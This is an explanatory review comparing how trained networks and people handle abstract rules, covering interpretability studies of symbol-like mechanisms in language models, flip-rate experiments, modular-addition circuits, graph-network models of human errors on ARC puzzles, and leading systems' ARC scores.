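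### Easy questions that models get wrong

Current models make fewer obvious mistakes than the networks in these studies, but some of their failures still look strange. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy. One question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many at the front have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

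The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. Kelly and colleagues also grouped the questions into families of four close variants and measured whether a model succeeded consistently across variants and repeated tries. On this measure, the same five models averaged 85.8%, with scores from 80.5% to 92.4%. Some of the drop comes from requiring several correct answers, since a model that is right 97% of the time would get four independent answers all right only 89% of the time.

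Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers. Giving models more time to reason helped much less with these questions than with text and symbols.

The choice of questions makes models look less like people than they would on a random sample of easy tasks. Each family began with a question that at least one of five earlier models had got wrong at least once in four tries. The researchers also selected questions for "shock value", meaning that a failure would seem absurd in such a capable model. A test made entirely of visual illusions would make human vision look just as strange. *HumanSightBench* (2026), another test of visual perception, also removed questions that were too easy for models, but doesn't specify which models it used for screening. Neither test can therefore show how often models fail on ordinary images.

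The errors show that the models and people differ somewhere between the question and the answer, but not where. A model might misperceive the steam and then count as a person would, or it might see every mug correctly and count differently. The test also has little to do with the abilities Ma and Peters asked about. Its creators planned a category for analogies, which would have been closest to the ABA puzzle, but the final version has no analogy questions. Only 32 questions are about manipulating symbols by rule.

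People struggle with sentences such as "The mouse the cat the dog chased bit ran", although they understand each construction in them. Fodor and Pylyshyn attributed this to limited memory and attention rather than to a missing rule, since people often do better with more time or with pencil and paper. By the same standard, an error that disappears when a model reasons for longer is weak evidence that the model lacks the right procedure. The visual errors, which extra reasoning does much less to fix, are more likely to reflect a difference in what the model extracts from the image.

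The consistency score also combines two kinds of failure with different implications. A model that counts the same mugs correctly on three tries out of four has an unreliable procedure, as a tired person might. A model that always succeeded with mugs but always failed with an equally clear picture of glasses would have a gap like those in a punctate mind, which would be much stronger evidence that it had no general procedure for counting.

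## Whether symbol-like computation in trained networks depends on attention

A system's answers and errors alone rarely show which procedure it uses, so researchers have also looked inside networks that solve the ABA puzzle. Yang and colleagues found what look like variables in Llama3-70B, a language model built on attention. Later experiments on small networks tested whether attention was the reason these appeared.

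### Three stages in a language model

A typical puzzle in the study had two complete examples and an incomplete third, such as "ga ti ga, fo mi fo, dax wug ?". Yang and colleagues proposed that three groups of attention heads solve it in turn:

- **Symbol abstraction heads**, in early layers, act at the last syllable of each complete example. The query of the second "ga" matches the key of the first "ga". The head then retrieves the position of the match within the example, not the syllable. Its output amounts to "same as the first", which labels the syllable as A. The second "fo" gets the same label.
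- **Symbolic induction heads**, in middle layers, act at the end of the sequence, where the model must produce the next token. They attend to the last syllables of the two complete examples and predict that another A comes next.
- **Retrieval heads**, in later layers, match the predicted A with the first syllable of the incomplete example and fetch the syllable itself, "dax".

If the examples were "ga ti ti, fo mi mi", the label would be B and the last stage would fetch "wug". The early heads resemble an Abstractor.

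Yang and colleagues used activation patching to test whether each group carries a variable or a token. In both comparisons, they took activity from a run with a slightly different puzzle and copied it into the run above, whose answer is "dax".

| Puzzle that supplies the activity | Its own answer | New answer if the activity carries a variable | New answer if it carries a token |
|---|---|---|---|
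| ti ga ga, mi fo fo, wug dax ? | dax | wug | dax |
| ga ti ga, fo mi fo, wug dax ? | wug | dax | wug |

The top puzzle follows the ABB rule, so its variable is B, and B in "dax wug ?" is "wug". The top puzzle's own answer is "dax", so activity that carried only the answer would change nothing. In the bottom row, the rule stays the same but the answer changes, so the predictions are reversed.

The effect size is the change in the difference between the model's scores for the two possible answers. If "wug" scored 5 less than "dax" before patching and 3 more afterwards, the effect is 8. Activity from the ABB puzzle had an effect in early layers, mostly at the last syllable of each example, and in middle layers at the end of the sequence. Activity from the other puzzle had an effect in later layers at the end of the sequence. The three-stage account predicts variables and tokens in these places.

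The heads' attention patterns and the effects of disabling them also support this. The heads with the largest effects attended to the predicted syllables, and the first two groups did so more sharply in the second example than in the first. When Yang and colleagues disabled these heads one after another, the probability of the correct answer quickly fell to zero. When they instead disabled the heads with the smallest effects in the same layers, they had to disable almost all of them to lower the probability as much.

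Representational similarity analysis showed that the output of the retrieval heads was organised by token, as expected. The output of the other two groups of heads was organised mainly by variable but also kept some information about the tokens. Yang and colleagues therefore describe the mechanism as an approximate form of symbol processing.

The symbolic heads in the middle stage seem to be different from ordinary induction heads, a simpler mechanism that might have explained that stage. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) describes induction heads that continue repeated sequences, so that after "ga ti" and a later "ga" they predict "ti". Some of these heads also match sequences that are merely similar. But a head's score as an ordinary induction head had a correlation of only 0.13 with its score as a symbolic one.

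This is good evidence that the model's answer depends on something more abstract than the syllables, but it is less clear that it depends on a variable. In every puzzle A was the first syllable and B the second, so a label meaning "A" would have had the same effects as one meaning "first place". Linking a place to the syllable in it is still variable binding, but a place is a less abstract role. Adding a filler word before the last pair would distinguish the two possibilities. Given "um dax wug ?", a system that used places would answer "um", while one that recognised the filler and used variables would answer "dax".

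### Training data and the flip rate

Studying a finished language model can't reveal whether its mechanism came from its architecture or its training data, because both are fixed. For *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb trained small networks from scratch and varied architecture and training data separately. Each network saw one complete example and the first two tokens of another, and had to supply that example's last token.

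Their main measure, the flip rate, tests whether a network has a signal for the rule that works for any tokens. They calculated it as follows:

- They ran the network on 1,000 ABA and 1,000 ABB prompts built from the same tokens, and averaged its activity at the third token for each rule. The difference between the two averages reflects the rule and not the tokens.
- On a new ABA prompt, they subtracted the ABA average from the activity at the third token and added the ABB average, in every layer at once. On a new ABB prompt they did the reverse.
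- The flip rate is the share of test prompts on which the network then gave exactly the answer that the other rule requires.

A network that had memorised a separate response to each pair of tokens would have no common signal to swap, so its flip rate should be low.

Li and Webb varied the diversity of the training data in four ways. One was to change the role-token bias, the share of the vocabulary that appears in only one role during training. At 100% bias, "ga" might always be an A and "ti" always a B, so a token's identity reveals its role.

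| What varied | Flip rate with little diversity | Flip rate with more diversity |
|---|---|---|
| Number of training examples | About 0% with 200 | 100% with 100,000 or more |
| Vocabulary size | 0% with 50 tokens, 5% with 100 | Close to 100% with 500 or more |
| Number of rules, with 100 tokens | 5% with 2 rules | 95% with 10 rules |
| Role-token bias | Near 0% at full bias | 98% with no bias |

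The effect of vocabulary size makes sense given how many pairs a network would have to memorise. Fifty tokens form 50 × 49 = 2,450 ordered pairs. With the two million training prompts Li and Webb used, each pair would start an example about 800 times. Ten thousand tokens form almost 100 million pairs, at least 98% of which would never start an example, so memorised pairs would be of little use on new prompts.

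The networks trained on 200 examples failed to learn the task. The small-vocabulary and biased networks are more informative, because they were accurate on ordinary test prompts but still had low flip rates. When Li and Webb reversed the roles of the tokens at test time, fully biased networks with 100 tokens failed, while networks with large vocabularies handled the reversal at every level of bias.

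The flip rate also depends on when it is measured. Li and Webb generally measured it when a network first reached 95% accuracy. With much longer training, networks with 50 or 100 tokens also developed high flip rates, well after they had become accurate. Timing might explain why unbiased networks with 100 tokens reached a flip rate of 98% in the training curves for the bias experiment but 5% in the vocabulary experiment.

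Li and Webb conclude that data diversity, not architecture, is the main cause of symbolic mechanisms. But network size also mattered in one of their comparisons. With 50 tokens, their usual 12-layer transformer had a flip rate of 0% when it first became accurate, while a 2-layer transformer had a flip rate of 96% at the same stage. They suggest that the smaller network lacked the capacity for the statistical shortcut. Size is part of a network's architecture, so the relevant quantity may be the diversity of the data relative to what the network can memorise.

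### Networks without attention

Li and Webb removed features of the transformer one at a time to find out which ones matter, using a vocabulary of 10,000 tokens. They also trained a multilayer perceptron, a network of fully connected layers with no attention.

| Network | Flip rate |
|---|---|
| Standard transformer | 100% |
| Transformer with separate perceptron weights for each position | 100% |
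| Transformer with one matrix for queries, keys and values | 100% |
| Transformer that scores matches with a small learned network, not a dot product | About 90% |
| Multilayer perceptron | 100% in all five runs |

Each change removes something that could plausibly help with symbols. Shared weights let a network treat a token the same way wherever it occurs. Separate queries, keys and values let it find an item by one property and retrieve another. Dot products are a natural way to measure sameness. Neither these features nor attention itself turned out to be necessary. The perceptron's flip rate fell as role-token bias rose, much as the transformer's did.

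Attention may still have made learning faster. The transformer reached its highest accuracy after about 20,000 training steps and the perceptron after about 40,000. But the transformer also had more than five times as many parameters, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of attention.

The perceptron still represented each token by the same learned vector in every position and reused those vectors to produce its answer. Comparing the first and third tokens is much easier when "ga" has the same vector in both positions. The experiment therefore shows that attention is unnecessary, but not that a network without any useful structure would do as well.

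The same flip rate is also weaker evidence for the perceptron. In the transformer, Li and Webb changed activity only at the third token, so the altered signal had to travel to the end of the sequence to affect the choice. The perceptron has no separate stream of activity for each token, so they changed its entire hidden activity in every layer, which could have altered the final choice directly. The result shows that the perceptron has a signal for the rule that doesn't depend on particular tokens, but Li and Webb leave open how the network computes or uses it.

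Two networks could even both have flip rates of 100% and compute the rule differently. One might check whether the third token matches the first, and the other whether it matches the second. They would give the same answer on every ABA and ABB prompt. But given the example "ga ti mi", which fits neither rule, neither network would find a match, so the first would choose ABB and the second would choose ABA.

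The small transformers developed symbol abstraction heads but, unlike Llama3-70B, no symbolic induction or retrieval heads. They seemed to apply the rule by gradually rotating their internal activity so that the output layer could read the correct one of the two query tokens.

Li and Webb supported this with linear classifiers. They used queries containing the same two tokens, such as "dax" and "wug", in either order. They trained the classifiers on ABA prompts to detect from the network's activity whether "dax" was the answer, then tested them on ABB prompts. "Dax" is the answer under ABA when it fills role A, but under ABB when it fills role B. On the ABB prompts, classifiers for the first five layers tracked the role and so always got the answer wrong, while those for the last five layers always got it right. The network thus converted roles into an answer differently from the language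 model. Li and Webb suspect that producing the missing heads would require more varied rules and more uncertainty about which rule applies.

### Symbols that a network has never seen

Attention may matter more for completely new symbols. Boix-Adserà, Saremi and colleagues (2023) proved in *When can transformers reason with abstract symbols?* that classical perceptrons cannot apply rules such as "same" and "different" to symbols absent from their training, however much data they receive. A perceptron can have separate input weights for "dax" in first place and "dax" in third place, so if "dax" never occurs in training, it cannot learn that the two are the same.

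This doesn't contradict Li and Webb's result. Their test prompts combined tokens in new ways, but the tokens apparently came from the training vocabulary, and their perceptron used the same vector for a token in every position.

For transformers, Boix-Adserà and colleagues proved a positive result that also involves data diversity. If a very wide one-layer transformer learns to label patterns from n examples, its error on unseen symbols is, with high probability, at most

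C√(log(1/δ)/n) + C√(1/ρ)

Here δ is the allowed chance of failure, C is a constant, and 1/ρ is the probability that the most common token appears in an example. If two different tokens fill A and B and all V tokens are equally likely, that probability is 2/V. The second term is then 0.14C for a vocabulary of 100 and 0.014C for one of 10,000. More examples do not reduce this term, so the guarantee requires a diverse vocabulary as well as a large dataset. The guarantee applies to a simplified case in which training adjusts only the last layer.

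The guarantee covers naming a pattern but not completing one. Boix-Adserà and colleagues also proved that transformers with large embedding vectors fail even to copy a symbol they have never seen, though adding one trainable number per attention head fixes this. *To See the Unseen* (2026) traces the failure to the collapse of unseen tokens' vectors during training, and reports signs of the same collapse in the Gemma 3 language models. People can easily repeat an unfamiliar syllable, but they can build it from familiar sounds, so repeating a syllable is not quite the same test as copying an unseen symbol.

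### Binding names to attributes

Li and Webb repeated their main experiments on a task that requires linking names to attributes. Given "Alice friendly Bob tall Bob", the network must answer "tall". The actual names and attributes were arbitrary tokens, with new pairings in every sequence.

Feng and Steinhardt proposed in 2024 that language models do this with binding identifiers. The model adds one internal label to "Alice" and "friendly" and another to "Bob" and "tall". When "Bob" appears again, the model looks up its label and retrieves the attribute with the same label. If the labels work this way, swapping them at the query should change the answer to "friendly".

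The swap worked every time in both a transformer and a perceptron trained on diverse data. The flip rate fell to 44% when each token had appeared only as a name or only as an attribute, and to 23% when the vocabulary was very small. The effect of diversity therefore isn't limited to the ABA puzzle, although it was weaker here.

Again, the label may just encode order, since one label went with the first pair and the other with the second. *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025) tested nine language models on ten binding tasks and found that they don't rely on order alone. Retrieval by position worked well near the beginning and end of a text but became unreliable in the middle. There the models relied more on two other mechanisms, one that finds an item through its partner and one that points to the item directly. A language model may therefore use several mechanisms at once to answer a simple question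 about who is tall, which makes it harder to tell whether it answers the way humans do.

### Different procedures for the same sum

Researchers who study circuits inside networks often assume that similar networks trained on similar data will form similar circuits. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (Sawant and Krejčí, 2026) calls this universality hypothesis a fundamental premise of the field. Modular addition, the arithmetic of clocks, has become a standard test of it. On a clock, 10 + 3 = 1 because the numbers start again after 12.

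Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, studied small networks that perform such sums with 59 numbers instead of 12. They mostly analyzed networks that place the numbers around a circle, and they described two ways that networks use the circle. On a circle of 12 numbers, for example, 10 lies at 300° and 3 at 90°.

- **The clock procedure** adds the angles. The total is 390°, which is the same as 30°, the position of 1. A network needs to multiply to do this, because cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y.
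- **The pizza procedure** finds the midpoint between the two positions, which lies inside the circle at an angle of 15°. Doubling that angle gives 30°. A network can do this approximately with absolute values, which ReLU units compute easily.

The pizza procedure fails when the two numbers lie on opposite sides of the circle, as in 10 + 4, because their midpoint is the centre, which has no angle. Networks reduce this problem by arranging the numbers on several circles in different orders, since numbers that are opposite on one circle are not opposite on another.

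Zhong and colleagues concluded that attention determines which of the two procedures a network uses. Networks with ordinary attention tended to use the clock procedure, and those with fixed, uniform attention used the pizza procedure. As the researchers gradually increased attention, networks switched quite sharply from pizza to clock, and wider networks needed more attention before they switched. All of these networks answered every test sum correctly, so their accuracy did not distinguish the two procedures.

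Later work disputes this. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, compared hundreds of trained networks and found that those with ordinary attention also form the midpoints of the pizza procedure. They argue that the clock procedure is possible but does not arise naturally. The exception to the pattern was a perceptron that received the two numbers side by side, as Li and Webb's perceptron received its tokens. Its first layer kept the two angles apart:

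(cos x, sin x, cos y, sin y)

The other networks added the two positions together:

(cos x + cos y, sin x + sin y)

A linear map turns the first form into the second, but no linear map can recover the separate angles from the second. In Yamins and Nayebi's terms, the two layers are not even weakly aligned. The later layers of all the networks came to represent the answer as a circle.

Whether these networks share an algorithm depends on how much detail the description includes. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) gives one description that covers them all, which resembles working out a number from its remainders. For example, if a number below 91 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10. The networks do something similar but approximate. Each group of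 units narrows down the answer, and together the groups single it out. Under this description, attention makes no difference to the algorithm, although it does affect the first layer. The same could be true of the ABA puzzle, but nobody can tell until someone works out how the perceptron solves it.

Even a detailed account of a network can show what a layer computes without explaining how. By trying every input, Zhong and colleagues established that the perceptron layer in their pizza networks doubles the angle. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) took up the separate question of how the layer does this.

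### Heuristics in language-model arithmetic

Large language models seem to do ordinary arithmetic in a less symbolic way. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, traced how Llama3-8B answers questions such as "226 − 68 =". They found no sign of the column method that children learn. Instead, many units each respond to a simple pattern and slightly raise the scores of the answers that fit it. One unit, for example, is active when the result lies between 150 and 180.

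In a simplified case, such hints could combine as follows. The range from 150 to 180 contains 31 possible answers. If other units favour numbers that end in 8, only 158, 168 and 178 remain, and adding a unit that favours the range from 140 to 165 leaves only 158. In the model, each hint makes some answers more likely without excluding the others, so hints can fail. Disabling all the units for one type of pattern lowered accuracy on the sums that pattern applied to by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%. The other patterns kept accuracy from falling further.

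Nikankin and colleagues report similar results for Llama3-70B, the model in which Yang and colleagues found symbol-like heads. One network can therefore use something like variables for one task and a collection of heuristics for another. The tasks may explain the difference. In the ABA puzzle any token can fill any role, so only the relations matter, whereas the answer to a sum depends on which numbers it contains. These models also treat a number such as 226 as a single token, which makes it harder to work digit by digit. Nikankin and colleagues accept that models that read digits separately might calculate differently.

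Heuristics can still be abstract in the sense that they apply across formats. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (Naganna, Sijan and Kalita, 2026) found that three Llama-3 models use many of the same units whether an arithmetic problem appears in symbols, in words or in computer code. When a model solved a problem in one format but not in another, copying the activity of the shared units from the successful run corrected more than 97% of the errors in addition and subtraction. This is a reason for caution about measures such as the flip rate, because a signal can be independent of surface form and control the answer yet still belong to a collection of heuristics.

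A network can also contain the quantities that an algorithm needs without evidently using them as the algorithm would. *The Shape of Addition* (2026) shows that a language model's activity during addition is grouped by the digit it is about to produce, and within each group by the carry from the previous column. Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, could also read carries from the activity of Olmo-3-7B, but had little success in changing them. If the model used carries as the column method does, swapping one should change only one digit of the answer. Activation patching never achieved this in 64 test cases, and a method that learns which part of the activity to swap succeeded at most 12.5% of the time. These failures might be due to the methods rather than the model.

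Dalton found clearer signs of an algorithm in the model's written working. After the last stage of training, which rewarded correct answers, blocking the model's attention to its own statements about carries disturbed its later predictions more than blocking its attention to comparable random passages. People also rely on written carries for long sums, so comparing the algorithms that people and models use may require looking at what they write down as well as their internal processes.

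### The human side of the comparison

The human evidence is much weaker. Gary Marcus and colleagues interpreted the result of their 1999 infant study as a sign that infants learn rules with variables, but later studies did not reproduce that result.

Even a reliable effect would have supported only part of the comparison with Llama3-70B. To tell ABB from ABA, an infant need only notice whether the last two syllables are the same. This resembles what the symbol abstraction heads do, but the infant doesn't have to predict a missing item or retrieve anything. Adults can complete the pattern, but their answers alone don't show how they do it.

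Nobody has found a circuit in the human brain that matches the three stages, and Yang and colleagues leave open whether the brain works in a similar way. They cite a 2013 simulation of the brain's prefrontal cortex and basal ganglia, by Trenton Kriete and colleagues, in which one variable could refer to another. The simulation shows that brain-like wiring could support such a step, but not that people's brains perform it. Recordings of brain activity during abstract reasoning can reveal what information is present, but Dalton's results show that knowing what information a system contains can be far from knowing how the system uses it.

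Yang and colleagues suggest that the brain, like the model, may process symbols only approximately. The model's variables keep traces of the tokens that fill them, and people's reasoning also depends on content that should be irrelevant. This is a reasonable conjecture, but a system of heuristics would also be sensitive to content, so the similarity does little to identify the mechanism.

Li and Webb's results with a perceptron also limit what brain activity could prove about attention. If researchers found activity that encodes the ABA rule regardless of the syllables, it would not show that people use anything like attention, because networks with and without attention both develop such a signal when their training is diverse enough. It would fit better with the idea that people and networks learn under the same constraint, which is that memorised combinations are of little use when most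 combinations are new.

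## Whether graph networks or their hand-built graphs explain human-like answers

The ABA puzzle has only two plausible answers, so mistakes on it reveal little about how people think. Puzzles in which people draw the answer reveal more, such as those in the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), which François Chollet published in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The same rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid.

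Ahn, Do and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Human Behavior During Abstract Rule Inference and Problem Solving*, chose 75 of these puzzles for experiments with people and called the set CogARC. In the larger experiment, 220 people solved 80% of the puzzles they tried, on average, with up to three attempts at each. Practice didn't improve accuracy, which fell slightly over the session. Many people also drew identical wrong answers. On a puzzle about completing a pinwheel pattern, 54 people were right on their first try, but more gave one of the three most common wrong answers.

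In *From Priors to Predictions*, Do, Ahn and colleagues (2025) tried to explain such mistakes with graph neural networks, using 13,606 human trials from CogARC. They hypothesized that people start with different assumptions about which things in a grid matter and how they relate. A graph can represent these assumptions explicitly.

### Turning a grid into a graph

The nodes determine what counts as a single object. In the graphs of Do and colleagues, a node can stand for one tile, a connected region of one colour, or all the tiles of one colour. Each node carries a position and a colour, and sometimes a size in tiles. The edges determine which objects can affect each other. For example, they can link a tile to its four nearest neighbours, to its diagonal neighbours as well, or to every other tile.

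The researchers trained a new network for each puzzle on its two to six examples, then gave it the new grid. The messages between two nodes depend on the distance between them but not on where they are in the grid, so shifting, rotating or reflecting the whole grid doesn't change how the nodes interact. This assumption is sensible for these puzzles, but the researchers built it in.

The networks solved 9 of the 75 puzzles when each tile was a node connected to all eight of its neighbours. All nine had local rules, such as expanding or shifting a shape. A graph network with one fixed, simple graph is therefore a poor model of how people solve these puzzles in general, and changing the graph gives more interesting results.

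### The recolouring puzzle

In one of the harder puzzles, connected regions of fewer than three tiles turn green and larger ones keep their colour. Do and colleagues built a graph with one node for each region, gave each node a colour and a size, and left out all the edges. After about 120 training steps on the four examples, the network solved the new grid.

When the researchers removed size from the nodes, the network never found the correct answer, whatever edges they added. It sometimes made one of two mistakes that people also make, turning all the blue and grey regions green or only the blue ones. *A Graph Neural Network Framework to Model Human Reasoning* (Do, Ahn and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the study, reported that 16 of 155 people made each mistake.

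A simplified version with invented numbers shows how the first mistake can arise. Suppose the examples contain these regions:

- Blue regions of 1, 2, 2 and 3 tiles
- Grey regions of 1, 2, 2 and 3 tiles
- Orange regions of 1, 3 and 4 tiles

Without sizes or edges, every blue region looks the same to the network, so it has to treat them all alike. Three of the four blue regions turn green, which makes green the best guess for blue. The same goes for grey, but most orange regions stay orange. On a new grid, the two graphs then give these answers:

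| Region in the new grid | Graph with colour and size | Graph with colour only |
|---|---|---|
| Blue, 1 tile | Green | Green |
| Blue, 4 tiles | Blue | Green |
| Grey, 2 tiles | Green | Green |
| Grey, 3 tiles | Grey | Green |
| Orange, 5 tiles | Orange | Orange |

Edges also affected the real networks' mistakes. In the 2024 version, the researchers produced the first mistake by linking regions of the same colour, and the second by linking only a few of the blue regions. In the later version, both mistakes were more likely when the density of connections in the new grid's graph differed from that in the examples' graphs. It's hard to say what a difference in density would correspond to in a person's thinking.

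This puzzle provides little evidence for graph networks as such. The graph that leads to the correct answer has no edges, so its nodes exchange no messages and the network processes each region separately. The first mistake doesn't require a graph network either, since a lookup table with the most common outcome for each colour would also make it. In both cases, the answer depends mainly on how the researchers defined a region and whether they included its size.

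### Fitting the graph to a person's answer

Do and colleagues also automated the choice of graph. In each round, their search tries a way of grouping tiles into nodes and removing edges, trains a network on the examples, and compares the network's answer for the new grid with a person's. It uses the result to choose the next graph, for up to 10,000 rounds. The network never trains on the person's answer, but the search uses that answer to select the graph and to decide which stage of the network's training to save.

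The graph that the search found for the correct answer to the pinwheel puzzle links every tile to every other. The graph it found for a common mistake, mirroring the pattern instead of rotating it, links only neighbouring tiles. The researchers then removed edges one at a time from the trained networks' input. Long diagonal edges mattered most for the correct answer, while the mirrored answer relied on short horizontal ones.

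Edges clearly matter here, so this result is better evidence for a relational explanation. But Do and colleagues point out that the network that solved the puzzle used a shortcut based on the axis of symmetry, whereas a person might mentally rotate each piece.

Another puzzle requires filling the area inside a green border with yellow. With the help of a human answer, the search found a graph that kept the black tiles inside the border and dropped the ones outside it. This solved the hard part of the puzzle, telling inside from outside, so the network only had to learn to turn black tiles yellow.

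The same graph of the new grid also led to a common mistake, in which part of the interior stays black, so the answer must also have depended on what the network learned. That may have depended on the graphs of the examples, which the search could choose separately. Two of the five example graphs clearly separated inside from outside for the correct answer, but only one did for the mistake.

A search that tries thousands of graphs may find a match by luck. Suppose each graph has a 1 in 1,000 chance of producing a given answer for reasons unrelated to how people think. The chance that at least one of 10,000 independent attempts produces it is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or more than 99.99%. A useful control would be to run the search on plausible answers that nobody gave. If it found graphs for those just as easily, its success with human mistakes would be little evidence that the graphs reflect how people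 think.

### Graphs as testable hypotheses

Do and colleagues present their method as a way to make hypotheses about human assumptions precise enough to test, and don't claim that their networks reason as people do. They acknowledge that different graphs can lead to the same answer, so a single answer can't reveal what someone assumed. To narrow the possibilities, they suggest tracking eye movements and looking for one graph that explains a person's successes and failures across many puzzles.

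This is a reasonable defence. If someone who recoloured all the blue regions was ignoring size, they should also recolour a blue region of ten tiles in another grid. If they don't, the hypothesis is wrong. In Ahn and colleagues' recordings of people drawing their answers, most people who made these mistakes went straight to their final answer, which counts against the alternative explanation that they got confused while drawing.

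Even a successful prediction of this kind would mostly be evidence that people represent colours and regions but not sizes. It would provide little evidence that people do anything like message passing, since many other learners would make the same mistake given the same description of the grid.

### Predicting whether objects will touch

The same problem came up earlier in research on physical prediction. *Physion* (Bear et al., 2021) compared people and networks at predicting whether two particular objects would touch, using realistic videos of objects that fall, roll, collide or knock each other over.

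*Benchmarks for Physical Reasoning AI* (2023) summarises the results. Networks that worked from the video without representing separate objects were right about 45% to 55% of the time, which is no better than chance. Those that did represent them generally reached about 55% to 65%. The best graph network came within a few percentage points of people's accuracy, and Bear and colleagues found that the graph networks' predictions were also more similar to people's.

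But the graph networks received the positions of the particles that made up each object, so they didn't have to interpret the video. Bear and colleagues concluded that the main obstacle for the other networks was extracting this kind of description from the video. That is plausible, but the experiment compared different inputs as well as different architectures. Some of the graph networks' similarity to people may also reflect their accuracy.

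Later work did not confirm that graphs or explicit objects are enough. In 2023, Hsiao-Yu Tung and colleagues released Physion++, a test in which outcomes depend on hidden properties such as mass and elasticity. Models that represented objects and their physical states still tended to do better, but every model fell far short of people and matched their predictions poorly. The same year, Aran Nayebi and colleagues compared several kinds of network with human judgments and recordings from monkeys' brains. The best match came from networks that use a pretrained video network's internal representation of a scene to predict how it will change. Networks trained to represent separate objects matched less well.

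### From pixels to objects

A graph network needs nodes, so something has to divide the image into things first. Object-centred learning tries to make a network do this without labels. One of the best-known methods is slot attention, which Francesco Locatello and colleagues introduced in 2020:

- An ordinary vision network turns the image into a vector for each location.
- A small number of "slots", which are also vectors, compete for these locations. If a location on a red ball scores 3 with one slot and 1 with another, softmax assigns 88% of it to the first slot and 12% to the second.
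- Each slot updates itself with a weighted average of the locations it has won, and the competition repeats a few times.
- The network then has to reconstruct the image from the slots. Training rewards a good reconstruction, and on simple scenes this often leads to one object per slot.

The slots compete here because each location's weights over the slots add up to 1, whereas in ordinary attention each query's weights over the items add up to 1.

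The method worked well on simple computer-generated scenes but had trouble with photographs. Later versions handled photographs better by reconstructing the internal features of a pretrained vision network instead of the pixels. In 2025, Alexander Rubinstein and colleagues argued that general-purpose segmentation models, which outline the objects in an image, now separate objects better than slots do. But these models learned partly from outlines drawn by people, so people still supply the entities through the training data instead of a hand-built graph.

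Some physical knowledge may not require explicit representations of objects. In 2025, Quentin Garrido and colleagues found that a network trained to fill in missing parts of natural videos could tell possible events from impossible ones, such as an object vanishing. The network had no built-in slots for objects and made its predictions in a learned internal code.

Solving the ARC puzzles takes more than separating objects, because the useful entities differ from puzzle to puzzle. The recolouring puzzle requires connected regions, the pinwheel puzzle tiles and their positions, and the yellow-filling puzzle an enclosed area. A method that always divided the same grid in the same way couldn't supply all of these, so the solver needs to be flexible in how it divides the grid as well as in how it gets from the parts to the answer.

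### How leading systems solve ARC puzzles

Leading AI systems now solve nearly all of these puzzles. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests, calls the original set ARC-AGI-1 and a harder set of grid puzzles ARC-AGI-2. For the latter, *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that between two and ten people tried each puzzle and at least two solved it. ARC-AGI-3 consists of games that come without instructions, and its score depends on how few actions a player needs compared with people. According to ARC Prize's *Results*, three of the leading models scored as follows in November 2026:

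| Model | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 | 98.5% | 95.8% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 98.5% | 94.2% | 99.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 98.5% | 93.8% | 97.7% |

Scores on the games depend heavily on the software around the model. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% in a set-up that preserved its reasoning between moves, compared with 70.3% in the standard set-up.

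These are language models, and many successful systems for the puzzles use one to write and test programs. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system that scored 87% on the public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-2. Several copies of the model write programs that transform the grids, and another copy inspects and revises their answers. For the games, the system keeps files of rules it has confirmed and hypotheses it has ruled out.

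In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues give the model a two-step procedure but leave it to find the objects. The model first turns the raw grid into objects, variables and relations, then writes a program for how they change and tests it against what happens in the game. *Schema* (2026) reports that two leading models completed all 25 public games with this method, whereas they completed 14 and 15 with ordinary coding tools.

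A newer model, GPT-6 Astra, did something similar without this procedure. ARC Prize reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that the model described the games with logical rules and developed its own shorthand to keep track of them.

Graph networks have contributed little to this success. Attention is a form of message passing, but nobody gives the language models a graph of the puzzle's regions. Some much smaller systems also work without such a graph. One is a network with about 7 million parameters that repeatedly revises its answer. The paper describing it won ARC Prize's top paper award for 2025. The network scored about 45% on ARC-AGI-1 but only about 8% on ARC-AGI-2.

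High scores don't show that the models solve the puzzles as people do. GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of the games' levels, which is itself a difference in behaviour. Its mistakes might be more informative than its scores. *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* (2026) points out that a program can reproduce every example and still get the new grid wrong. Researchers could check whether such programs produce the same wrong answers that people share in CogARC, without choosing a graph to make them match.

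## Whether brains and trained networks reuse parts of tasks in the same way

In a simpler kind of flexible mapping than the ARC puzzles require, the same picture can need different responses under different rules. Monkeys can learn such tasks, so researchers can record from their individual neurons and compare the recordings with trained networks. Ma and Peters thought deep networks were bad at flexible mapping and that attention might help. Yet most of the networks in this comparison are recurrent and have no attention.

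### One stimulus, two rules

Suppose an animal sees a red or green object shaped like a "bunny" or a "tee" and answers by looking to the upper left or the lower right. Under the colour rule, red means lower right and green means upper left. Under the shape rule, a tee means lower right and a bunny means upper left. A red bunny therefore requires opposite responses under the two rules.

The rule signal must change how much each feature affects the response, because a signal that only pushed the eyes in one direction wouldn't work. Switching from the shape rule to the colour rule has to move the response to a red bunny from upper left to lower right, but it has to move the response to a green tee from lower right to upper left.

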